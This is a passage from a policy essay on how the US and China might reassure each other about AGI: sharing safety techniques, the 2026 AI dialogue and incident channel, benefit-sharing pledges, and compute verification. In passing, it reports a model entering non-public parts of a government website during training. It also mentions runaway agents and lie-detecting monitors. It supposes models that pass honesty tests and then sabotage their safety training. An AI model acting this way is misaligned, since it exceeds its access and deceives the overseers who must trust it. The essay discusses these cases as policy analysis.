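They then compare four areas of work:

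| Area | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Measuring how much compute a training run used | A partner could build in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country could bend the standards to favor its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner could use the cluster to build something dangerous |
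| Evaluations | Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | The tests could show a rival how to get more out of its own models |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and protocols the safer areas, but they do not advise against the other two. Verification mostly confirms claims that a country has already made, and protocols mostly write down what both sides already know. Some work in the other two areas is harmless. For example, a test for biased answers reveals no military secrets.

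Evaluations are risky to share because testers have to draw out a model's full abilities to learn how much harm it could do. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Testers use this instruction to find hidden abilities, but anyone can use it to make a model more capable. A good test of a model's bioweapons skills would also give a weapons program a score to aim for.

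The study ranks areas by risk but leaves their benefits for later research, which limits what a government can conclude from it. A protocol that records common knowledge is safe to share partly because the rival learns so little from it. Intelligence agencies would probably be most reluctant to share the tests that would do most to prevent a catastrophe.

American and Chinese researchers already share a good deal of knowledge about AI safety. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign co-author. China can already download published techniques, so an American government that wanted to show it was serious would have to share something it had previously withheld.

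### The objection that safety is also capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of a safety method that improved performance. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, and it also helped turn erratic text generators into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use.

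The same would be true of a method that made an AGI follow instructions reliably. An army can't give much responsibility to a system that ignores one order in fifty. If American researchers fixed that and told China how, Chinese commanders could trust their systems with longer and more dangerous missions. The systems would be less likely to act against their owners, but China might still use them to attack Taiwan.

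This objection is strong against methods that make models more obedient, and weaker against methods that only detect trouble. A monitor that detects when a model lies to its testers doesn't make the model better at its job, though it may give the model's owners the confidence to use it. The effect of sharing also depends on what China would do without American help. Sharing would speed up deployment if the Chinese army would otherwise wait until its systems were reliable, but if the army would use unreliable systems anyway, Americans might be safer facing reliable ones.

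### When better safety leads to more risk

Even a technique with no military use could backfire if it encouraged everyone to develop AI faster. Drivers with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. Robert Trager, one of Bucknall's co-authors, has helped develop formal models of this problem, in which developers trade safety against performance. A safety advance makes any given level of performance less dangerous, but developers can respond by pushing performance further, sometimes enough to raise the total risk.

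A simple example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose each country in a race can develop AGI slowly, with a 2% chance of disaster, or quickly, with a 20% chance. Each wants to win enough to accept up to 12 percentage points of extra risk for the sake of speed. Going fast adds 18 points, so both go slowly. Then one of them shares a safety technique:

| Effect of the technique | Risk if slow | Risk if fast | Extra risk from speed | Choice | Actual risk |
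|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 2% | 20% | 18 points | Slow | 2% |
| Cuts risk by a quarter | 1.5% | 15% | 13.5 points | Slow | 1.5% |
| Cuts risk by half | 1% | 10% | 9 points | Fast | 10% |
| Cuts risk by 95% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | Fast | 1% |

The technique that halves the danger of both slow and fast development makes a disaster five times as likely, because the racers are no longer afraid enough to go slowly. A weaker technique reduces the risk because the racers still go slowly. A much stronger one also reduces it, because it makes fast development safer than slow development used to be.

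Sharing does reduce the risk if the countries are already racing as fast as they can. If they would accept 25 percentage points of extra risk, they go fast from the start, and halving the danger cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. So sharing helps when it removes more risk than the countries add in response, and countries already racing at full speed can add little.

It is unclear which case describes 2026. The race is plainly fast, but fear seems to restrain some developers. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced in September that they were slowing development. A moderately good safety technique might persuade them to speed up again. An agreement on pace would solve this by preventing any developer from using the safety gain to go faster.

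### The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on

The United States and China have a forum, which grew out of trade talks, where they could discuss sharing safety techniques. China's commerce ministry said on September 24, 2026, that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At those talks the American side, led by Treasury Secretary Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

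Xi was in Washington that week on a state visit, and the two governments published the results separately. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. They agree on the substance, which is a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The differences are small:

- The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text says "AI" throughout.
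- The White House says the two countries "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese text has them agreeing to establish it.
- The next exchange would take place "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement as item seven. It also lists a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries will conclude as soon as possible. Neither government has explained which communication line an officer should use if an AI incident involves the armed forces.

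Neither text requires anyone to share a technique or even report an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that acting together is very difficult because they value AI for competition.

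### Two agendas for November

Bessent described the American plans in New York on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The two sides would also discuss how to keep the technology subject to human judgment and would set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

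The risk of the exchange on testing would depend on what "best practices" means. If the Americans explain that a laboratory should test a model before its own staff use it, they are discussing protocols, one of the safer areas in the 2025 study, but if they hand over the test for germ-weapon skills, they are sharing an evaluation. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might start with limited, nonsensitive technical information.

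Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the Chinese side of the talks and set out a more detailed Chinese agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It suggests that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report. It also calls for more countries to have a say in AI governance, which is close to what Kratsios ruled out.

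Both agendas cover incidents, but the Chinese version is more demanding. Bessent spoke of a channel through which either side can send a warning, while Yuyuan Tantian wants rules about when a side must send one, with consequences for silence. A channel without rules lets each country report only the incidents that suit it, though Washington might expect Beijing to break such rules, and a commentary account can't commit the Chinese government to them.

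### What counts as an incident

Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert, as EconoTimes noted a week after Bessent's speech. Berkowitz had raised much the same questions in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that the two sides hoped to agree on the main AI risks, including runaway agents, which are autonomous AI systems that their owners can no longer control.

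A recent case shows why the threshold matters. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. If the website had belonged to the Chinese health ministry, Chinese security officials would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers and might have blamed American spies. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

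An alert could prevent that mistake, but only if Beijing believed it. A government whose hackers had been caught would also say that its AI had acted without permission. An alert is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because a spy would have kept quiet. It is more convincing still if it includes the model's activity logs and explains how to shut the intruder out.

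The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. A nuclear detonation is hard to confuse with anything else. For AI, a workable threshold for notification might be a model entering a computer system in the other country without authorization. This narrow threshold would miss a model that had escaped but not yet done anything, but both sides would understand what it meant.

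Speed is another difficulty, since a runaway agent can do a lot within hours and Washington cannot warn Beijing about a problem until it hears of it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that an AGI project copy CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

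A crisis line also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US secretary of defense. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would build that habit and show each side what the other's reports normally look like.

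### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear whether the promised exchange happened. EconoTimes reported that, as of November 17, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said the leaders' November 19 meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI there, including the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. On November 24, a photo caption in Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November.

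By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of a separate round, an agenda or any agreed testing practices. The governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange, officials may have met quietly, or the round may have been delayed. Abiri's commentary proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

### Telling a rival about a pause

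The most valuable thing a program could tell a rival is that it had stopped because it found something frightening. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting both technical staff and leaders trigger an emergency pause in a US project. At formal checkpoints, the project could go ahead only if its developers made a positive case that the next stage was safe. The project's Geopolitics Division would plan the diplomacy to follow if the project discovered an unacceptable risk. For that diplomacy to work, the United States would have to tell China about the pause and show it the evidence.

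If the project paused and kept quiet, China could run into the same danger a few months later. But an announcement alone would not be believable, because a leader that wanted its rival to slow down would also claim that the technology had turned out to be dangerous, and then carry on in secret.

China would not have to trust an American announcement if it could reproduce the evidence behind it. Suppose American researchers found that models above a certain size passed every honesty test and then sabotaged their own safety training. They could give Chinese researchers the experiment that exposed this, to run on a Chinese model. If the Chinese model did the same, Beijing would have its own evidence for stopping.

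This works only if China's models are advanced enough to show the problem. If they are well behind, Chinese scientists would need to examine the American model itself, which is what the project most wants to protect. Even a careful disclosure would reveal to Beijing roughly how capable the American system was.

A real pause would also give the rival a chance to catch up, so a project's leaders would be tempted to hide it. That risk makes disclosing a pause a fairly credible signal, provided that China can check that the work has actually stopped. Disclosing a pause well would be hard for leaders who had never disclosed anything before. Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to report worrying abilities to the project's leaders long before they are bad enough to require a pause. The government could pass some of these early reports to China, which would give Chinese scientists practice in checking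 American evidence while the stakes were still low.

### How much a rival would learn

Sharing safety techniques does worst on the question of imitation, one of the five to ask of any assurance. A hostile government would also share methods for preventing accidents, since an accident would ruin its plans too. It would be less willing to report its own embarrassing failures, and least willing to reveal a pause that its rival could exploit, so those disclosures are better evidence of a government's intentions than sharing software is.

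A rival such as China can test a technique that the American program shares, but it cannot see what the program has held back or whether the program uses the technique itself. It might find out about a concealed incident only through its own spies or after the damage had spread. The penalty for concealment would be small. China could stop sharing in return, but an American program that was far ahead might have little to learn from China.

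Sharing has one advantage over the promises about military use. A safety technique works from the day it arrives and no later president can take it back, whereas a promise to leave Chinese submarines alone has to hold for years. The dialogue is easier to lose because it began inside the trade consultations. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal were already straining relations a day after the Shenzhen meeting. If the trade talks collapsed, the people who are supposed to warn each other about a runaway AI might stop talking too.

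## Pledges to share the benefits

The United States could pledge to give rival states a share of what AGI produces. A safer American program would do little to reassure China if China still expected to end up poor and weak compared with a country that had millions of artificial scientists. A share of the gains would give China a reason to want the program to succeed.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI, defines benefit sharing as work that helps other countries to gain from AI, economically or in other ways, and to do so sooner. The report covers sharing the resources that go into AI (such as chips and trained people), the AI systems themselves, and the money they earn. It also counts a say in decisions about AI as a benefit. A country could also share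 finished products, such as medicines that AI helped to discover.

These forms differ in how easily the giver could take them back and in how much they would help a hostile rival:

| What the program shares | Could it take the benefit back? | Help to a hostile rival |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model over the internet | Yes, within minutes | Some, though the provider can monitor and limit use |
| A copy of the model weights | No | A great deal |
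| Advanced chips | Not easily, but it could stop sending new ones | A great deal |
| Money | Not once the rival has spent it | Some, since money can buy weapons |
| Medicines | It could stop shipments, but not recall a published formula | Little |
| A say in decisions | Yes, unless the rival has a real veto | Depends on the decisions |

A rival can't rely on a benefit that the giver can withdraw at will, and most benefits that the giver can't withdraw are dangerous to share. The published formula for a cancer drug is a rare exception, because Chinese factories could keep making the drug however bad relations became, and healthier Chinese people would not threaten the United States. But a drug would not be enough to persuade any government to give up its own AGI project.

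### Aid and bargains

Most writing on benefit sharing is about poor countries. Dennis and colleagues calculate that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month in early 2025, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet access. Cheaper models and better networks would help them, and a donor could provide both without asking for anything in return.

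China's situation is different. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most poor countries but not in China. A pledge to China would also be a bargain, in which the United States offered benefits and China held back from racing or sabotage.

Aid to other countries would not reassure China and might worry it. Dennis and colleagues note that officials in the Trump administration want to spread American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence. If the United States gave free AI to Kenyan hospitals, patients would benefit, but China might see this as an attempt to shut Chinese companies out of Africa.

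Dennis and colleagues discuss bargains with rivals only briefly. They suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might offer competitors limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect sharing with rivals to be harder, politically and for security reasons, than sharing with anyone else.

### The bargains that advocates propose

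In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner proposes two groups of partners. Close democratic allies would build superintelligence together, as Britain and the United States pooled their atomic work under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. A broader group of countries, including non-democracies, would receive "the peaceful benefits of superintelligence" and a US commitment not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept restrictions on AI with both civilian and military uses.

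*The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, proposes making an offer to China and other adversaries only once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits and guarantee not to interfere in their affairs, and they would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner considers an earlier treaty fanciful because, if a lead of a few months could be decisive, each side would be too tempted to break it and too afraid that the other would.

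Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, suggests a bargain that the United States could offer sooner. The United States would give competitors narrow AI models that are mainly useful for defense, and in return they would credibly commit to stop certain high-risk AI development and to leave American model weights alone. With its lead secure, the United States could then slow down and do more safety work. Justen also lists ways to make shared AI less risky, such as offering models one to three generations old, monitoring their use or limiting how fast they run.

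These precautions would make the offer less attractive. A Chinese hospital might accept a monitored American model, but the Chinese army would not send its questions through American servers. Sharing defensive AI can also be dangerous. A model that helps engineers find and fix security holes in Chinese software could probably find holes in American software too. Justen also warns that sharing better missile defenses could upset nuclear deterrence. Defenses against biological weapons look safer to share.

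Plan A, a proposal from July 2026, asks rivals to give up less. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supports the plan, argues in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that the deal should also spread AI broadly, and that GDP might double every year even with the slowdown. China would keep its own laboratories and get most of its benefits from its own work, so it would depend much less on American promises to share. However, both countries would have to trust the verification much more.

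### Sharing power as well

Aschenbrenner's offer would leave the United States in control of superintelligence and everyone else dependent on its goodwill. Justen doubts that China would stop its most advanced work on these terms, because the United States could later break the agreement and keep the technology to itself. Justen therefore distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from "power-sharing", which changes it. Sharing the weights of the best models would be power-sharing, as would granting a veto over major decisions about building or using them.

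The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI development, argues in a reply to Aschenbrenner that if a race to AGI might kill everyone, the United States could do better by cooperating on limits. This argument is about how much AI anyone should build and doesn't address who should control it.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want both countries to get the most powerful AI at the same time, so that neither can dominate the other. Copying a model costs almost nothing, and one country's use of it doesn't interfere with another's, but a model is worth little to a country that can't run it. A country with 10,000 times less compute than its rival could run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival ran, so Goldstein and Salib would split the compute for running AI about equally. Because either country could share an inferior model and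 keep a better one secret, they would also have the two governments run the world's best laboratory together.

Sharing power solves much of the problem of trust, because a country with its own copy of the model doesn't have to wait for anyone to keep a promise. But it would also give up the American lead, which Aschenbrenner wants partly to allow time for safety work and partly because he fears that a dictator with superintelligence could never be overthrown. The disagreement is over whether a Chinese government with equally good AI would be more dangerous than one that expects to be permanently inferior.

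### What a promised share is worth

Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 100, and a rival has a 20% chance of doing so at a cost of 10. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to the rival. The leader promises it a share worth 30 if it stays out of the race. The rival accepts if it sees a 50% chance that the leader will keep its promise, since the offer is then worth 15, but races if it sees only a 30% chance, which makes the offer worth 9.

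Belief therefore counts as much as generosity. The less the rival believes the leader, the more the leader has to promise:

| Rival's estimate of the chance of payment | Share at which it would be indifferent |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 30% | 33 |
| 20% | 50 |
| 10% | 100, the whole prize |

A distrusted leader can't easily overcome that distrust by offering more, because it would save more by breaking a larger promise. A very generous promise may therefore be less believable than a modest one.

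The example ignores how vulnerable a rival would be if it stopped racing and the leader then broke its promise. Had the rival raced and narrowly lost, it could have defended itself with AI nearly as good as the winner's. If lacking such AI lowers the rival's payoff by a further 20 whenever the leader breaks its promise, a share of 30 with a 50% chance of being delivered is worth only 5. The rival will then race unless it is more than 60% confident that the leader will keep its promise.

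This seems to support Aschenbrenner's timing, since a rival with no chance of winning would lose 10 by racing and might accept even a doubtful promise. But China could see that moment coming. While it still had some chance of winning, it could also choose sabotage or attack, which would be most tempting just before the American lead became decisive. The United States would also be making its promise when it had the least need to keep it.

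### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

On October 11, 1986, President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland. Reagan was promoting the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program for a shield against nuclear missiles. Gorbachev feared that the United States could attack first and then use the shield to stop the Soviet Union's remaining missiles. Reagan replied that the United States had no such aim. He proposed that both countries eliminate their ballistic missiles and offered to sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defense as they did so.

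Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the sharing offer seriously. The U.S. State Department's declassified *Memorandum of Conversation* paraphrases his reasons. He said the United States would not let the Soviets have oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories". He added that giving away high technology would be "a second American Revolution", and that it would not happen. Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev said he doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

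Reagan was probably sincere. He had talked about sharing missile defense with the Soviets since at least 1984, and he repeated the offer the next morning. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session records him saying the United States would share its research "out of our own self-interest", because a technology would threaten no one if everyone had it.

But Reagan could not have kept the promise himself. Under the American proposal in the State Department's record of the final session, neither side could deploy a shield until the end of 1996, after both had destroyed their missiles, and Reagan had to leave office in January 1989. His successors would have had a strong reason to refuse to share the shield, because engineers who know exactly how it works also know how to get past it. In 1993 the Clinton administration closed SDI, which had not produced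 a shield to share.

Gorbachev asked instead for both countries to confine work on space-based defenses to laboratories for ten years. He also said that an agreement with a winner and a loser would not last, because the loser would later try to undermine it. Reagan refused the limit, and the summit ended without an agreement. The limit would have started to protect the Soviet Union at once, while the promised share was at least ten years away. China might also prefer limits on American AI to a share in it.

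The remark about milk factories was a good argument. The United States would have given up very little by selling one, so its refusal revealed more about its intentions than a sale would have. A government that wouldn't share dairy equipment in 1986 was unlikely to share its best military technology ten years later.

### Atoms for Peace

Aschenbrenner's precedent for sharing is Atoms for Peace, which began with President Dwight Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity. The agency opened in 1957, and over the years the United States provided dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this an explicit bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get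 them and could expect help with peaceful nuclear technology.

Some people saw the danger early. In 1954 Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, warned Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that power reactors would also produce material for bombs. An aide later had to explain to Dulles that Molotov was right.

In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. In May 1974 it set off a nuclear device containing plutonium from that reactor. The Indian government called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had broken no promise. India had good physicists and a nuclear-armed neighbor in China, so it might have built a bomb without this help, but the help made the work easier.

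India also had reason to complain about an American promise. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for a power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, for thirty years. After the explosion, Congress passed a law that barred nuclear fuel exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, American deliveries stopped, and France took over as supplier in the early 1980s. Many Americans blamed India, but Congress had changed the terms halfway through the contract. A country that gave up its own AI project in return for thirty years of American AI would have to expect the same.

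In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner describes sharing nuclear technology in return for restraint as "the only path that's been shown to work". Nuclear weapons did spread less than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine do today. It is hard to say how much shared reactors contributed to this, because American military protection and American threats also kept countries from building bombs.

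Atoms for Peace did not persuade the Soviet Union, a rival superpower, to give up its nuclear weapons or stop building more, and the United States kept building them too. The precedent therefore supports Aschenbrenner's offer to smaller countries much better than his offer to China.

### Chip controls and China's own promises

China can judge American promises by what the United States lets it buy now, as Gorbachev did. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around American restrictions by renting advanced chips in other countries. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to supply such chips for data centers that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. They also need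 one to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

An American official could reply that nobody gives away in advance what they hope to trade. The controls may also make China readier to bargain, by reducing its chance of winning a race. In the earlier example, cutting that chance from 20% to 15% would halve the value of racing, from 10 to 5. But the controls could also make the promise less believable. Suppose the rival thought it had a 40% chance of receiving its share of 30. The promise would be worth 12, more than the 10 from racing, so the rival would accept. If the controls cut its estimate to 15%, the promise would be worth 4.5, less than the 5 from racing, so the rival would race despite its worse odds.

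China already appears reluctant to depend on American supplies. AsiaOne reports that the most advanced AI chip China can buy under license is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Treasury Secretary Bessent said China has placed few orders for the H200 while it tries to develop its own chips, though he thinks China is many years behind. If China will forgo a better chip it can buy today, it is unlikely to give up its own AI for access to American models later.

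The United States has no better reason to rely on Chinese promises than China has to rely on American ones. China made "shared benefits" one of the three principles of its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and Dennis and colleagues note that it includes AI infrastructure and products for poorer countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI. These are mostly offers of aid, and they do not specify what Americans would get if China built AGI first. China also tightened its controls on rare earth exports in 2025, so an American president could doubt a promise from Xi to share AGI, much as Gorbachev doubted Reagan's offer to share missile defenses while the United States was withholding lesser technology.

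China's open-weight models are better evidence of a willingness to share, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it, whatever Beijing decides later. But developers that release this year's model can still withhold next year's, and they would have the most reason to withhold an AGI.

### Three objections

Pledging to share benefits could be a mistake even if the rival believes the pledge. One danger is that sharing would strengthen the rival. It could buy missiles with the money it saves on hospitals, and a model that speeds up drug research might also speed up work on poisons. The second risk is a good argument for sharing medicines instead of the AI that designs them.

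The leader could also lose its lead by sharing. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which shared technology brings the follower close enough to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. If sharing raised the rival's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, racing would be worth 20 to the rival instead of 10, and the leader would have to promise twice as much to keep it out. Justen points out that a rival might even speed up its program to get a better offer.

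The rival's main concern is that nobody could enforce the pledge. Rich countries have long had a United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. By Dennis and colleagues' count, only five of 31 met it in 2023, and the others suffered no penalty. An AGI pledge would be even harder to enforce if the country that made it had a decisive lead.

### Installments, escrow and ownership

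Paying in installments limits how much either side can lose at once. Justen suggests that China could halt an advanced AI program without dismantling it, so it could start again if the United States cheated. China would take each further step after another American payment. This works only if China could still catch up after a restart. If American AI kept improving during the halt, China's ability to resume would soon be of little use.

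Another remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable until both sides have done what they promised. The agreement that freed the American hostages in Iran in January 1981 used it successfully. The two governments did not trust each other, so the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian money into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money was released on the agreed terms once Algeria confirmed that the hostages had left Iran. The same agreement contained the American pledge not to intervene in Iran's affairs, which was not backed by escrow and did not last.

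Escrow would make a large difference in the example. A promised share of 30 with a 30% chance of payment was worth only 9. Suppose the leader puts 10 of the 30 in a neutral account, to be paid once inspectors confirm that the rival has stopped. If the rival fully trusts the account but still sees only a 30% chance of receiving the other 20, the offer is worth 10 + 6 = 16, and the rival accepts. Money suits this arrangement better than chips. The November rule applies to American chips in Singapore and Brazil, so a neutral country might need Washington's permission to hand them over.

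Ownership stakes would give a rival a lasting interest in the program's success. Dennis and colleagues describe a proposal for a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. If China held such shares, it would lose money by sabotaging the companies' data centers. But American law would govern the shares, so the United States could freeze them. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

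Companies can also promise in advance to give away very large profits. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in 2025, long before its profits were close to reaching it.

China would be safer owning assets on its own territory. If American AI designed better batteries and medicines, Chinese companies could own the factories that made them and learn the whole production process. A later American president could withhold the next design but could not close the factories. The United States could begin with factories for products that have little military use, such as milk.

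## Offers of verification

China could see for itself whether a promised factory had opened. It could not see what an American data center was computing, and several of the other assurances depend on that. An offer of verification would let it check. At a minimum, China would want to know:

1. how much compute the program has, including any that the United States has not declared
2. what the program uses that compute for
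3. how able the resulting models are
4. whether the armed forces keep to any limits on military use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checks on declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors must confirm that the operator's models came from the training it describes and have the properties it claims. They must also rule out undeclared computing, both in known data centers and in secret ones. A cheater will look for the weakest of these four checks, so strength in the other three doesn't help much.

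The methods they describe mostly cover work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, which leaves a large gap in verifying military limits. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could restrict the use of weapons data in training, but add that small models may be good enough for narrow military tasks. A navy might hunt submarines with a model that runs on a few racks of servers, so China would do better to watch the navy's sensors.

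### Why uranium is easier to inspect

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure what a nuclear plant has been making. Uranium fuel for most power stations is 3–5% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while uranium for bombs is usually about 90%. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors in an AI data center would find no such physical trace. A chip used last month to design a virus looks the same as one used to translate novels. Inspectors therefore have to watch the computing while it happens, or rely on records that the operator can't forge.

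Verifiers have one advantage, because large training runs need chips that very few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Most verification schemes therefore begin with the chips.

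### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a registry of who owns each AI chip and where it is. Inspectors would visit declared data centers, check a random sample of chips against the registry, and install cameras so that nobody could move chips unnoticed between visits. Scher and Thiergart think it is technically feasible for governments to start this within a year. The political obstacles are larger, because a country would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most valuable buildings.

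A registry shows how many chips are at declared sites, but a government could evade it by leaving some chips off. This would be easiest at the start, because nobody has tracked the millions of chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because inspectors can follow them from the factory.

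Chips could also report their location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply, and a fast reply would prove that the chip was nearby. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so a state that extracted the key could have another device reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to prevent this, and they estimate that the location system would take two to four years to set up.

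Some of these tools may be tested in export enforcement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections of data centers as relatively established, and audits of the compute that cloud companies provide to customers as novel. It suggests that using the tools for export controls could prepare them for later international agreements. That makes sense technically, but China would first encounter them as a way to deny it chips, which could make it less willing to accept them in an agreement.

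### Looking for secret data centers

Governments could use satellites today to look for data centers without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this works well for data centers with at least about 10,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit based on an Nvidia chip. A data center of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, a computer program identified every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can have the same sort of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

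These figures assume that nobody is hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state making a serious effort could hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips at a secret site, though the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. The state would need pressure vessels, which few factories make, and power cables, which are laid by ships that broadcast their positions. Spies would have the best chance of finding the site during construction. A data center would be easier to hide in a disused mine because technicians could still get in to make repairs.

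If the host country hands over its electricity records, inspectors can also use them to choose which buildings to visit, because data centers draw nearly constant power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and a state could hide its consumption by building its own generators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

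### How many hidden chips are too many

The parties to an agreement will not be able to find every chip, so they have to decide how many missing ones they can accept. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. Then 100,000 such chips do about 3.5 × 10²⁴ useful operations a day, and in about 29 days they reach 10²⁶, the size at which President Biden's executive order required companies to report a training run. If a government declared 90,000 of the chips and hid the other 10,000, the hidden chips would need about 290 days to do the same amount of computation.

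The same arithmetic gives very different results for other limits:

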